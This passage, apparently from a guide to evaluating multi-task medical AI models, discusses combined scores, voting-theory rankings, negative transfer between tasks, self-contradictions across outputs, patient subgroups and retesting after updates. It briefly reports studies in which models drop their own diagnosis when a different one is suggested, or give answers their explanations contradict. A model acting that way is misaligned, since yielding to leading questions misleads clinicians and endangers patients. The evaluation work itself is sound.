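The last row uses the test plan's screening pass marks of 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Model A's measured values meet both. Model B's AUROC of 0.75 is too low to reach both on any ordinary ROC curve. If the pass mark for reporting were making fewer errors than the fixed normal text, B would pass and A would fail. A hospital that looked at the separate results could use A to sort the reading list and B to draft reports, which no single total would suggest.

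The geometric mean and the minimum both keep strong scores from hiding a weak task, but both are unstable. A model with normalised scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01 has a geometric mean of 0.29. Raising the 0.01 to 0.02, a change that could easily be noise, increases the mean to 0.35, while raising all three strong scores to 1.00 increases it only to 0.32. The minimum is also biased downward. If a model's true score is 0.50 on each of four tasks and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the four measured scores will average about 0.45.

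### The UNICORN score

UNICORN's main measure is the normalised mean. Stegeman and colleagues use a minimal reference method as the baseline for each of the 20 tasks and weight the tasks equally. Their own baseline system scored 0.38 overall and between 0.00 and 0.82 on individual tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical text | 8 | 0.63 |
| Pathology images | 6 | 0.34 |
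| Describing a tissue slide in words | 1 | 0.14 |
| Radiology images | 5 | 0.08 |

Normalising makes weak results easier to recognise. The system's raw score of 0.90 for extracting lesion sizes looks excellent, but it became 0.60 after normalisation. Its raw AUROC of 0.67 for predicting whether a lung nodule is malignant became 0.33. The plain mean of the 20 raw scores would have been 0.48.

But the overall score of 0.38 describes none of the four groups well, and it depends on how many tasks the organisers chose for each. If UNICORN had eight radiology image tasks and five text tasks, instead of five and eight, the same system would score about 0.30 with the same group averages. Weighting every task equally favours clinical text, which gets 40% of the total weight.

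The 0.38 also comes from seven models, which Stegeman and colleagues combined because no public model could handle all the tasks. They included separate models for pathology slides, CT, MRI and text. The rules also differed between task groups. For images, the model had to stay frozen while a small add-on learned each task from a few dozen labelled examples. For text, participants could fine-tune the model or put the examples in its prompt. Stegeman and colleagues warn that these differences can affect how the task groups compare, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.08 only partly reflects how much better the system reads text than scans.

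### Averages of unlike measures

Some benchmarks skip normalisation and average whatever they measured. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicalMC*, follow simulated patients from admission to discharge and score each model on 11 measures. These include accuracy for choosing the department, F1 for the diagnosis, marks from an LLM judge for the reasoning, and the overlap between the model's treatment plan and the expected one. The headline figure is their plain mean. These are three of the models on the English cases when Qwen3-Next played the patient and the examiner:

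| Model | Final diagnosis, F1 | Differential diagnosis, judge's mark | Treatment on later days, overlap | Mean of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.6 | 60.7 | 6.2 | 45.8 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 6.3 | 45.4 |
| MedGemma | 71.4 | 64.3 | 6.7 | 45.3 |

Baichuan-M2 and MedGemma have the same mean score, but their final-diagnosis scores differ by 11 points. GPT-5-mini has the highest mean of the three, but it scores 31 points below Baichuan-M2 on the final diagnosis.

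Every model scores in single digits in the treatment column, while a medical student who answered 100 sampled cases scored 92. A model that doubled its overlap from 6.3 to 12.6 would gain only 0.6 points on the mean. Treatment planning therefore has almost no influence on the ranking, even though the models trail the student furthest there.

Ranking the models by their mean score also gave a different order from clinicians' ratings. Three experienced doctors rated the models' decisions on 50 English records without knowing which model had made them. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat the highest mark, 9.0 out of 10, and Mixtral-8x22B 8.2. In the main English results, Mixtral had a mean of 49.8 and DeepSeek 44.7. Fifty records is a small sample, but a headline figure should still place the model the doctors rated highest near the top.

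### Ranks and win rates

Ranks avoid the problem of units because they use only the order of the models on each task. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* ranks nine models by pairwise win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins over 37 benchmarks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking matters now only as an example of the method:

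| Model | Win rate | Spread of the win rate (standard deviation) | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini tie on win rate, but o3-mini has the higher macro-average. In the published scores, DeepSeek R1 is ahead on 19 of the 37 benchmarks, o3-mini is ahead on 14, and they tie on four. But o3-mini wins by larger margins, and one benchmark, where it scored 0.64 to DeepSeek R1's 0.22, accounts for more than half of the gap between their macro-averages. The macro-average includes that full margin, whereas a lead of 0.01 would have counted the same toward the win rate.

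Neither figure is enough for a hospital to choose a model. DeepSeek R1 has the higher average score for communicating with patients (0.89 against 0.84), while o3-mini has the higher average for supporting clinical decisions (0.77 against 0.70).

The spread column is easy to misread because a low spread, which the table's notes present as a sign of consistency, can come from consistently poor results. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lowest spread, but it finished last and lost to most of the other models most of the time. Spread is useful only for models that already perform acceptably.

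### What voting theory adds

Ranking models on several criteria is mathematically the same as holding an election in which each criterion is a voter. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to study HELM MMLU, a general-knowledge test that covers 57 subjects and records each model's accuracy, speed and answer length.

Majority voting across criteria can produce a cycle with no winner. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length, so each model lost to another by two criteria to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

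Average rank always produces an order, but adding an irrelevant model can change the order of the others. For each of 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models and added a 16th that was less accurate than all of them. In 44 subjects, they found a case in which the added model reversed the order of two of the original 15. Pairwise win rate has the same fault because it always ranks models in the same order as average rank.

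Suppose three weak models join the comparison of invented models. All three are worse than both A and B at screening, detection and diagnosis, and their reports are worse than B's but better than A's. Beating A's reports is easy, since even the fixed normal text does so. A then falls from second to fifth on reports, and its average rank worsens from 1.25 to 2.00. B's average rank stays at 1.75, so B overtakes A although neither model has changed.

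A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why no rule avoids every such problem. With three or more candidates, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant candidates and preventing a single voter from always deciding. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real benchmarks don't produce every possible set of rankings. Majority voting works, for instance, if no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of models. It also works for an odd number of criteria if the models can be arranged along a line, such as from small to large, so that each criterion's ranking peaks at one point and falls steadily on either side.

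In their data, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Voting was consistent in 100% of cases with three accuracy measures, but in 81% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. Four clinical tasks that draw on different abilities are probably closer to the mixed set of measures, and a vote across four tasks can also end in a two–two tie.

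When majority voting produces a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, testers can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

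A consistent ranking can still be a bad basis for a clinical choice. If model A beats model B on three of four tasks, majority voting ranks A above B without contradiction. But the vote doesn't account for how badly A does on the fourth task or how much harm a wrong report can cause.

### Polygon area

Rao and colleagues combine their five domain scores into one number, the PrIME-LLM score, using a radar chart. The chart plots each domain score on its own axis around a circle and joins the points into a polygon. The PrIME-LLM score is the area of the model's polygon divided by the area of the polygon for a model that scores 100% in every domain.

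With five equally spaced axes, the polygon consists of five triangles, and the area of each is ½ × a × b × sin 72°, where a and b are the scores on two neighbouring axes. The constant ½ × sin 72° also appears in the area of the perfect polygon, so it cancels, and the score is the mean of the five products of neighbouring scores. For scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 in that order, this gives:

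(0.04 + 0.18 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.18) / 5 = 0.40

Putting the same scores in the order 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 gives:

(0.18 + 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.81 + 0.18) / 5 = 0.31

The model's abilities are the same in both cases. *A theory of best choice selection through objective arguments* (2024) points out that the order of the axes doesn't affect the area with three criteria, because every pair of axes is adjacent, but that four criteria can give three different areas.

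Mass General Brigham argues that averaging across tasks may mask weaknesses, but the area can also be higher for an uneven model than for a balanced one, although Rao and colleagues write that it "rewards balanced competence". A model that scores 0.62 on every axis has the same mean as the uneven model above, and its area is 0.62² = 0.38. The uneven model's area is 0.40 with the axes in one order and 0.31 in the other, because the area is larger when weak domains are next to each other. If the axes follow the order in which Rao and colleagues list the domains, the two weakest, differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, are adjacent.

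The score also separates models more widely than accuracy does, ranging from 0.64 to 0.78 instead of 0.81 to 0.90. Rao and colleagues treat this as evidence that accuracy obscures important differences, but most of the extra spread probably comes from multiplying scores together. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a range about as wide as the score's. The two measures rank the 21 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

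Anyone who wants to keep the chart can remove the dependence on order. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) describes a version with auxiliary axes between the real ones, so that the area each score adds doesn't depend on its position. A simpler fix is to average the products of all pairs of scores, not just neighbouring ones. This gives 0.36 for the uneven model, whatever the order of its scores, and 0.38 for the balanced one, so it does reward balance.

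### How strong is the evidence for a winner?

A higher mean does not establish that one model is better in any broader sense. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three checks on the claim that one model outperforms another over several tasks:

- Size: the average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the lead between tasks, should be above 0.2.
- Consistency: the leader should win on more than 60% of tasks.
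- Stability: reversing the result should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Oh applied these checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards for language, images, speech, video, tables and forecasting. Between 39% and 75% of the winners by mean score failed at least one check. Some of those failures are unsurprising because the pairs include nearly equal models, such as the top two on HELM MMLU, which were 0.08% apart. Failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims to be the best are concentrated. Sampling 57 subjects instead of seven did not make the rankings noticeably more robust, so adding similar tasks to a clinical test is unlikely to separate closely matched models.

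Model A leads B by 0.42 on screening, 0.01 on detection and 0.33 on diagnosis, and trails by 0.63 on reports. Its average lead of 0.03 is only 0.07 standard deviations, so it fails the first check. It passes the second because it leads on 75% of the tasks. It also passes the third, even though dropping screening would put B ahead. No model can fail that check with only four tasks, because removing one already removes 25% of them. The check was designed for longer lists of tasks, and a tester with four should instead recalculate the result without each task in turn.

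Each task score is also uncertain. B's 55 right diagnoses out of 100 have a 95% interval from 45% to 64%. That alone puts its mean between 0.47 and 0.53, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be noise. Testers can calculate an interval for the difference between two models by bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculate every score for both models, and do this thousands of times. Drawing whole patients preserves the correlation between task scores.

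### Testing several tasks at once

A test of four tasks needs a rule for what counts as success, and the statistics depend on that rule. Suppose each task has its own significance test. A model that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck (the false alarm rate), and a model that is good enough has an 80% chance of passing (the power).

If a model must pass all four tasks, the testers don't need to correct for multiple tests. A model that is inadequate on reports has at most a 5% chance of approval, however many other tasks it passes. But if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a model that is good enough on all four tasks passes them all only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 95% power per test, which takes roughly 60% more patients. The four tests will usually be related when they use the same patients, so the true chance at 80%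 power per test probably lies between 41% and 80%.

If success on any one task is enough, the risk is instead a false alarm. A model that is no better than its comparator on any of the four tasks still has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of at least one apparent gain when each task is tested at 5%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tasks and test each at 1.25%. Alternatively, the testers can rank the tasks by importance before the test, test each in order at 5%, and stop at the first failure. That keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%, but a failure on the first task rules out any claim of success on the rest.

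A single combined score needs only one statistical test, which is part of its appeal to developers with few patients. But a significant gain is evidence only that the combined score improved, so it would not justify a claim that the model writes better reports.

### One number or a profile?

One argument for a single score is that a hospital usually buys one model, so somebody will weigh the tasks against each other anyway, and a published formula is more open than a committee's impression. A single score also makes it easy to follow progress between versions. It gives developers a reason to work on every task, because a team that ignores radiology images cannot do well on the UNICORN score. With a long list of scores, people can quote selectively, since almost every model is best at something. Oh accepts that mean scores help to identify good models, but not that they justify claims of superiority.

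The case against averaging task scores is stronger for clinical use. An average assumes that a gain on one task makes up for a loss on another, which is often untrue for patients. Better screening doesn't help a patient whose report puts a nodule in the wrong lung. The weights also reflect a judgment about harm, though few users would recognise it. Equal weights treat a 0.1 gain in detection as worth the same as a 0.1 gain in reporting, but radiologists haven't been asked whether they agree. Averaging can also encourage developers to work on whichever task is easiest to improve, even if it is already good enough.

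A profile with pass marks avoids this trade, but a pass mark of 85% is no less arbitrary than a weight of 25%. A model that scores 84.9% fails and one that scores 85.1% passes, although the difference is almost certainly noise. Pass marks also don't help to choose between models that pass everything.

The two methods work best in sequence. Testers first apply the pass marks, which are based on the harm each kind of error can do, and reject or restrict any model that misses one. They then use a single weighted score to choose among the remaining models, with weights the hospital fixed before it saw any results. A hospital that mainly wants draft reports might give reporting half the weight. The publication should include the normalised score, interval and baseline for each task so that other hospitals can apply their own weights.

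## Checking whether tasks harm or contradict each other

A multi-task model can have two faults that four separate task scores do not reveal. Training it on one task may have made it worse at another, which testers can find only by comparing it with a second version of the model. Its outputs for the same patient may also contradict each other, so testers need to compare the outputs patient by patient.

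### Measuring negative transfer

Negative transfer is a drop in a model's performance on one task caused by training it on another. It can happen because every task adjusts the same weights. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) studied this outside medicine in 24 pairs of unlike tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Training a model on one task generally lowered its performance on the other, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of the loss, so the overlap was probably one cause.

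To measure negative transfer, testers start from one base model and train it once per task alone and once on all tasks together. Each task keeps the same training examples and test patients in both versions. If the developer only writes prompts, the equivalent comparison is four separate requests against one request for all four outputs. For each task:

relative change = (score with all tasks − score with one task) / score with one task

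The sign flips for measures such as errors per report, where lower is better. The average relative change is the plain mean over the tasks. Suppose the invented model's developer makes this comparison:

| Task (invented) | Trained alone | Trained on all four | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.96 | +6.7% |
| Detection, F1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | +27.5% |
| Reporting, errors per report | 0.7 | 0.9 | −28.6% |
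| Diagnosis, right out of 100 | 80 | 85 | +6.3% |
| Average | | | +3.0% |

The version trained only on reports has fewer errors than the fixed normal text, which has 0.8 errors per report, but the joint version does not. The hospital would be better off with a separate model for reports, even though the average is positive and the developer could truthfully say that joint training helped.

Relative changes also depend heavily on the starting point. An F1 that rises from 0.10 to 0.20 counts as +100% and can outweigh moderate losses on several other tasks in the average, so the developer should always report each task's change beside the average. Training runs with different random seeds give slightly different models, so the developer should train both versions a few times before treating a change of 1% or 2% as real.

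### What the comparisons have found

*Multi-Task Training with In-Domain Language Models for Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023) made an early comparison using DR.BENCH, a set of six tasks built from clinical notes and medical exam questions. It trained six small language models on all six tasks and, separately, on only the hardest, which was to list a patient's problems from a progress note. Joint training lowered ROUGE-L on that task by 0.9 to 2.9 points for the four models that had not previously been trained on clinical notes, and raised it by 0.3 and 0.9 points for the two that had. With only 86 test notes, each score had a margin of error of about four points either way, so none of these differences is reliable alone. The study did not score the other five tasks, so it does not show whether joint training improved them.

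Joint training may also have caused a loss that the measure didn't detect. The best model scored 28.55 with joint training and 28.28 without it, but a critical care physician who read the outputs found that the single-task version drew better conclusions. In one case of sepsis, the single-task version named the bowel infection responsible, while the joint version wrote that the source was unclear.

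The training data can matter as much as the number of tasks. In *Enhancing Multi-task Learning Capability of Medical Generalist Foundation Model*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained medical models on seven chest X-ray tasks with two sets of data. Each image had annotations for about four tasks in the first set, while most images had an annotation for only one task in the second. Training on the first set gave average relative gains of 3% to 21% over the second, depending on the model. The model with the 3% gain still got worse on 3 of the 16 measures. In another experiment with a standard architecture, the average gain was 29%, but the three measures of report quality changed by +3%, −1% and +6%. Zhu and colleagues average over measures instead of tasks, so a task with four measures counts four times as much as a task with one. Both versions of each model were trained on all seven tasks,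 so the gains do not rule out negative transfer.

Results from IMT-CXR, the chest X-ray model by Xu and colleagues that classifies, locates, outlines and reports, partly support joint training. The F1 for diseases named in its reports was 33.1 when the model was trained on all four tasks, 31.7 without localisation and 31.5 without classification. The published comparison does not give the effect on the other tasks. A separate experiment varied each task's share of the training. Giving classification half of the training produced the best AUROC for classification (75.4) but the worst Dice score for outlining the lungs (88.2, against 91.7 when outlining had the largest share). The tasks therefore competed to some extent, and Xu and colleagues list negative transfer among the model's possible limitations.

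The most complete comparison comes from *Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning*, an entry in the FLARE 2026 challenge. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The developers tried six separate adapters, one per task, and a single adapter shared by all six. These are the validation scores, with the relative changes calculated from them:

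| Task and measure | Separate adapters | Shared adapter | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, balanced accuracy | 0.757 | 0.783 | +3.4% |
| Detection, F1 | 0.114 | 0.201 | +75.7% |
| Several labels at once, F1 | 0.448 | 0.445 | −0.8% |
| Reporting, CRIMSON | 0.870 | 0.856 | −1.6% |
| Predicting a number, mean absolute error | 15.09 | 15.50 | −2.8% |
| Counting cells, mean absolute error | 287.0 | 275.6 | +4.0% |
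| Average | | | +13.0% |

Without detection, the average change falls from 13.0% to 0.4%. Three tasks gained and three lost, mostly by amounts that could be noise. Whether a task gains or loses can also depend on the patients. On a second validation set, the shared adapter was 7% worse at classification instead of 3% better.

The final system combined both designs. After training a shared adapter and six task adapters together, the developers froze the shared one and refined each task adapter alone. Detection F1 rose from 0.134 to 0.273 in this second stage. Refining one task adapter cannot harm performance on another task, because each request uses only the shared adapter and its own task adapter. However, the system has to identify which task each request belongs to.

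Between validation and the final test, balanced accuracy fell from 0.869 to 0.851, the error in predicting a number grew from 12.8 to 17.4, and F1 for several labels fell from 0.49 to 0.48, while detection F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.79. The validation images for detection came from two breast ultrasound collections, and the developers suspect that the test images were of a different kind. A change of patients moved the detection score far more than any choice of adapter did, which is a reason to measure negative transfer on the hospital's own patients.

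Joint training can also greatly improve performance on a task with little data. *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026) compared one joint model with six separate adapters. For HER2, a protein that guides the choice of cancer drugs, macro F1 was 0.31 with a separate adapter and 0.97 with joint training. HER2 had 1,597 training examples, against 6,240 for tumour stage. The six separate adapters had a combined macro F1 of 0.914. This cannot be the plain mean of the six scores, which would be at most 0.885 even if the other five were perfect. The paper must weight the tasks in some other way, so the combined score barely reflects the failure on HER2.

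### Contradictions about one patient

The 50 invented patients with nodules received a yes/no answer, marks on the scan and a draft report. The model flags 45 of them, puts a correct mark on 36 and names the nodule in the reports of 33. All three hold for 30 patients, or 60%, with an interval from 46% to 72%. If the errors fell on patients independently, only about 21 would have all three, so the model tends to fail on the same patients. The full breakdown is:

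| Yes/no answer | Correct mark | Nodule in the report | Patients (invented) | What may happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 | The outputs agree and are right |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | A doctor who reads only the report never learns of the nodule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | The radiologist has to search for the nodule |
| Yes | No | No | 9 | The radiologist may take the flag for a false alarm |
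| No | Yes | No | 2 | The scan waits in the ordinary queue, and the report omits the nodule |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | The scan waits, but the report names the nodule |
| No | No | No | 2 | The outputs agree and are wrong |

The outputs contradict each other for 18 patients. For 15 of these patients, the report leaves out a nodule that another output found. These are the most dangerous contradictions, because someone could act on the report alone and send the patient home. The two patients whose only contradiction is a missing mark face much less risk, because both the flag and the report point to the nodule.

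Contradictions can also serve as warnings. Software can detect them without a reference standard, so a hospital can run the check on every new patient. In the example, the check would catch 15 of the 17 reports that omit a nodule. It would miss the other two because all three outputs are wrong for those patients, so agreement should never count as proof that the outputs are correct.

The former smoker is among the 30 despite the missed nodule in the left lung, because one marked and reported nodule is enough to pass. Testers should therefore compare the outputs nodule by nodule, checking the lobe as well as the presence of each one. They should also compare the diagnosis and the reasons for it with the report. A diagnosis of lung cancer contradicts a report that describes normal lungs, and a reason such as "growth since the previous scan" contradicts a report that lists no earlier scan.

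The check can be wrong because software must first turn the report into a list of findings. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) compares reports with an image classifier's scores. Simple language rules caught 98.2% of omissions, about as many as a language model trained for the task (97.4%). Without that training, the same model judged only 52.7% of all test items correctly. Testers should validate their method on reports that a radiologist has read.

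A test report should include the whole table of patterns, with the dangerous ones counted separately. It should also include how often the model contradicts itself when given the same request twice, since some of the 18 contradictions may come from random variation between runs.

### Studies of contradictions

No study seems to have counted, patient by patient, how often a medical model's yes/no answer, marks, report and diagnosis disagree. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It asked four open models to assign a mammogram a category, state their confidence and explain the choice in one sentence. Software then extracted the category that the explanation supported.

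On one collection of mammograms, every model gave a wrong answer with a right explanation in fewer than 5% of cases on every task. Both were wrong more often, in 56% of BI-RADS cases for MedGemma and 92% for Qwen2-VL. A check for contradictions would therefore miss most of these models' errors unless the answer and the explanation named two different wrong categories.

The low rate probably understates the problem. The model writes its explanation in the same response, right after its answer, which makes consistency easier than it would be across four separate requests. The software also accepts a matching category even when the description does not fit it. In the published example, InternVL3 chose BI-RADS 0, meaning the patient needs more imaging, but described a normal breast, which is BI-RADS 1. The correct category was 0, so the model got credit for an answer that its description contradicts.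 MedGemma also described a normal breast, chose BI-RADS 1 and was marked wrong.

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, gave six models three requests about each of 856 chest X-rays: describe the findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding, and list possible diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash made an error in 20.8% of its yes/no answers and 95.7% of its descriptions, so for at least 75% of the X-rays it must have answered the question correctly but written a faulty description. Not all of these are contradictions, because the question and the faulty sentence may concern different findings. The yes/no result is also weak, because the right answer was "no" to 21% of the questions, and a program that always answers "yes" would make errors at almost the same rate. Wang and Li also counted contradictions within single outputs and found 149 in about 12,800 outputs from five models, or roughly 1%.

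A model can also contradict itself when the same question is asked in a different form. The seven models in *ROUNDS* (2026) averaged 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without, so on average they must have been right in one format and wrong in the other on at least about a fifth of the questions. In *Green Shielding* (2026), a model first gave its own diagnosis and was then asked whether a different one was correct. After the second question, it abandoned its original diagnosis in 22% of cases on MedQA and 35% on MedXpertQA, another set of exam questions. A doctor who asks an open question and then a yes/no question about the same patient could easily get two incompatible answers.

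### Groups of patients within one task

A model can also score well on a task overall while failing for one group of patients. Suppose 40 of the 50 invented patients with nodules were scanned on a new scanner and 10 on an old one. The model flags 39 of the first group and 6 of the second. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it is 98% on the new scanner and 60% on the old one.

Ten patients are enough to suspect a gap this large, although the interval for the old scanner runs from 31% to 83%. Detecting smaller gaps takes many more patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true sensitivities of 90% and 80%, testers need about 200 patients with nodules in each group, or about 4,000 scans per group at 5% prevalence.

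Few tests include enough patients to check every combination of age, sex, language, scanner, hospital and disease subtype. Testers should choose a few groups beforehand, such as those a failure would harm most or those rare in the training data. They should report the number of patients and the uncertainty interval for each group. With many groups, some will appear to differ by chance, so an unplanned finding needs a second test on new patients.

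Wang and Li recently reported that GPT-5.1 made errors in 71.1% of outputs overall and Gemini 3 Flash in 71.2%. On normal X-rays, the figures were 54.0% and 89.1%, so a hospital that mostly screens healthy people would see a large difference between the two models.

The imaging method can matter just as much. In *Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning*, balanced accuracy on the validation set with published labels was 0.57 overall, but it ranged from 0.89 on ultrasound to 0.50 on mammograms and 0.27 on endoscopy images. The questions also differed between imaging methods, which may explain part of the range. The model classified 7 of the 16 endoscopy images correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 23% to 67%. Endoscopy also had only 64 training examples, compared with 4,206 for dental X-rays. Repeating examples from the smaller groups during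 training raised overall balanced accuracy by only about 0.001 or less.

A patient's identity can affect a model's answers even when it is medically irrelevant. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that mentions of sexual orientation or religion distort language models' accuracy and confidence on medical questions. Testers can look for this by changing only the identity in each case and comparing the two answers. Each case then serves as its own control, so the test needs far fewer patients than a comparison of separate groups.

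Xu and colleagues could not analyse IMT-CXR by age, sex or ethnicity because their sources did not consistently include this information. A hospital that assembles its own test set should collect these details from the start.

### Retesting after an update

Updating a model for one task can make it worse at another. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) describes a medical model that, after further training on answers alone, stopped producing the boxes that show where a finding is. A small amount of training on boxes brought them back. A team that retested only the answers would have missed the loss. In *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a model for mental-health texts became slightly worse at recognising emotions after further training on positive and negative sentiment.

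Testers should rerun every task after any change to the weights, the prompt or the supplier's version, including tasks that the change was not meant to affect. They should also compare the old and new results case by case, because a score can rise even when the model fails on cases it used to get right. Suppose an update raises the number of invented nodule patients that the model flags from 45 to 46 out of 50. The new version could have found four of the five patients that the old one missed and missed three that the old one found. A radiologist who has learned where the old version was reliable will not expect those three new failures.

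A case-by-case comparison could go as follows:

1. Run the old version twice on the same cases and count how many answers change by chance.
2. Run the new version and sort the cases into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, newly right and newly wrong.
3. Have a clinician read every newly wrong case and rate its possible harm.
4. Repeat the contradiction table, because a changed report may now disagree with an unchanged yes/no answer.
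5. Keep the old version if the newly wrong cases exceed a limit set before the update.

Four newly right cases and three newly wrong ones are no evidence that either version is better overall. The clinician's reading matters more here than the score. Testers should keep a separate set of cases for these routine checks, so that repeated use doesn't make the main test set less reliable.

A supplier may also change a hosted model without telling the hospital. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real cases, lists 18 kinds of failure, including one in which the same system gave materially different answers to the same case on different dates. Random variation could explain some of these changes. To tell a model change from random variation, a hospital can send the same 50 or 100 cases every week and watch for a jump in the number of changed answers. Where the supplier allows it, the hospital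 should also fix the model version in its contract.

A manufacturer can describe planned updates to an AI device in its original application under the US FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024. The plan includes the method for testing the updates and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The assessment should compare the updated device with the original and consider how the updates affect each other. Under FDA guidance from 2020, the manufacturer of a product with several functions should assess whether functions outside the FDA's review could make the reviewed function less safe or effective. This would apply to a model that screens under FDA review and also drafts letters outside it. Neither document limits how many new errors an update may introduce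 or how often a model's outputs may contradict each other, so the hospital has to set its own limits.
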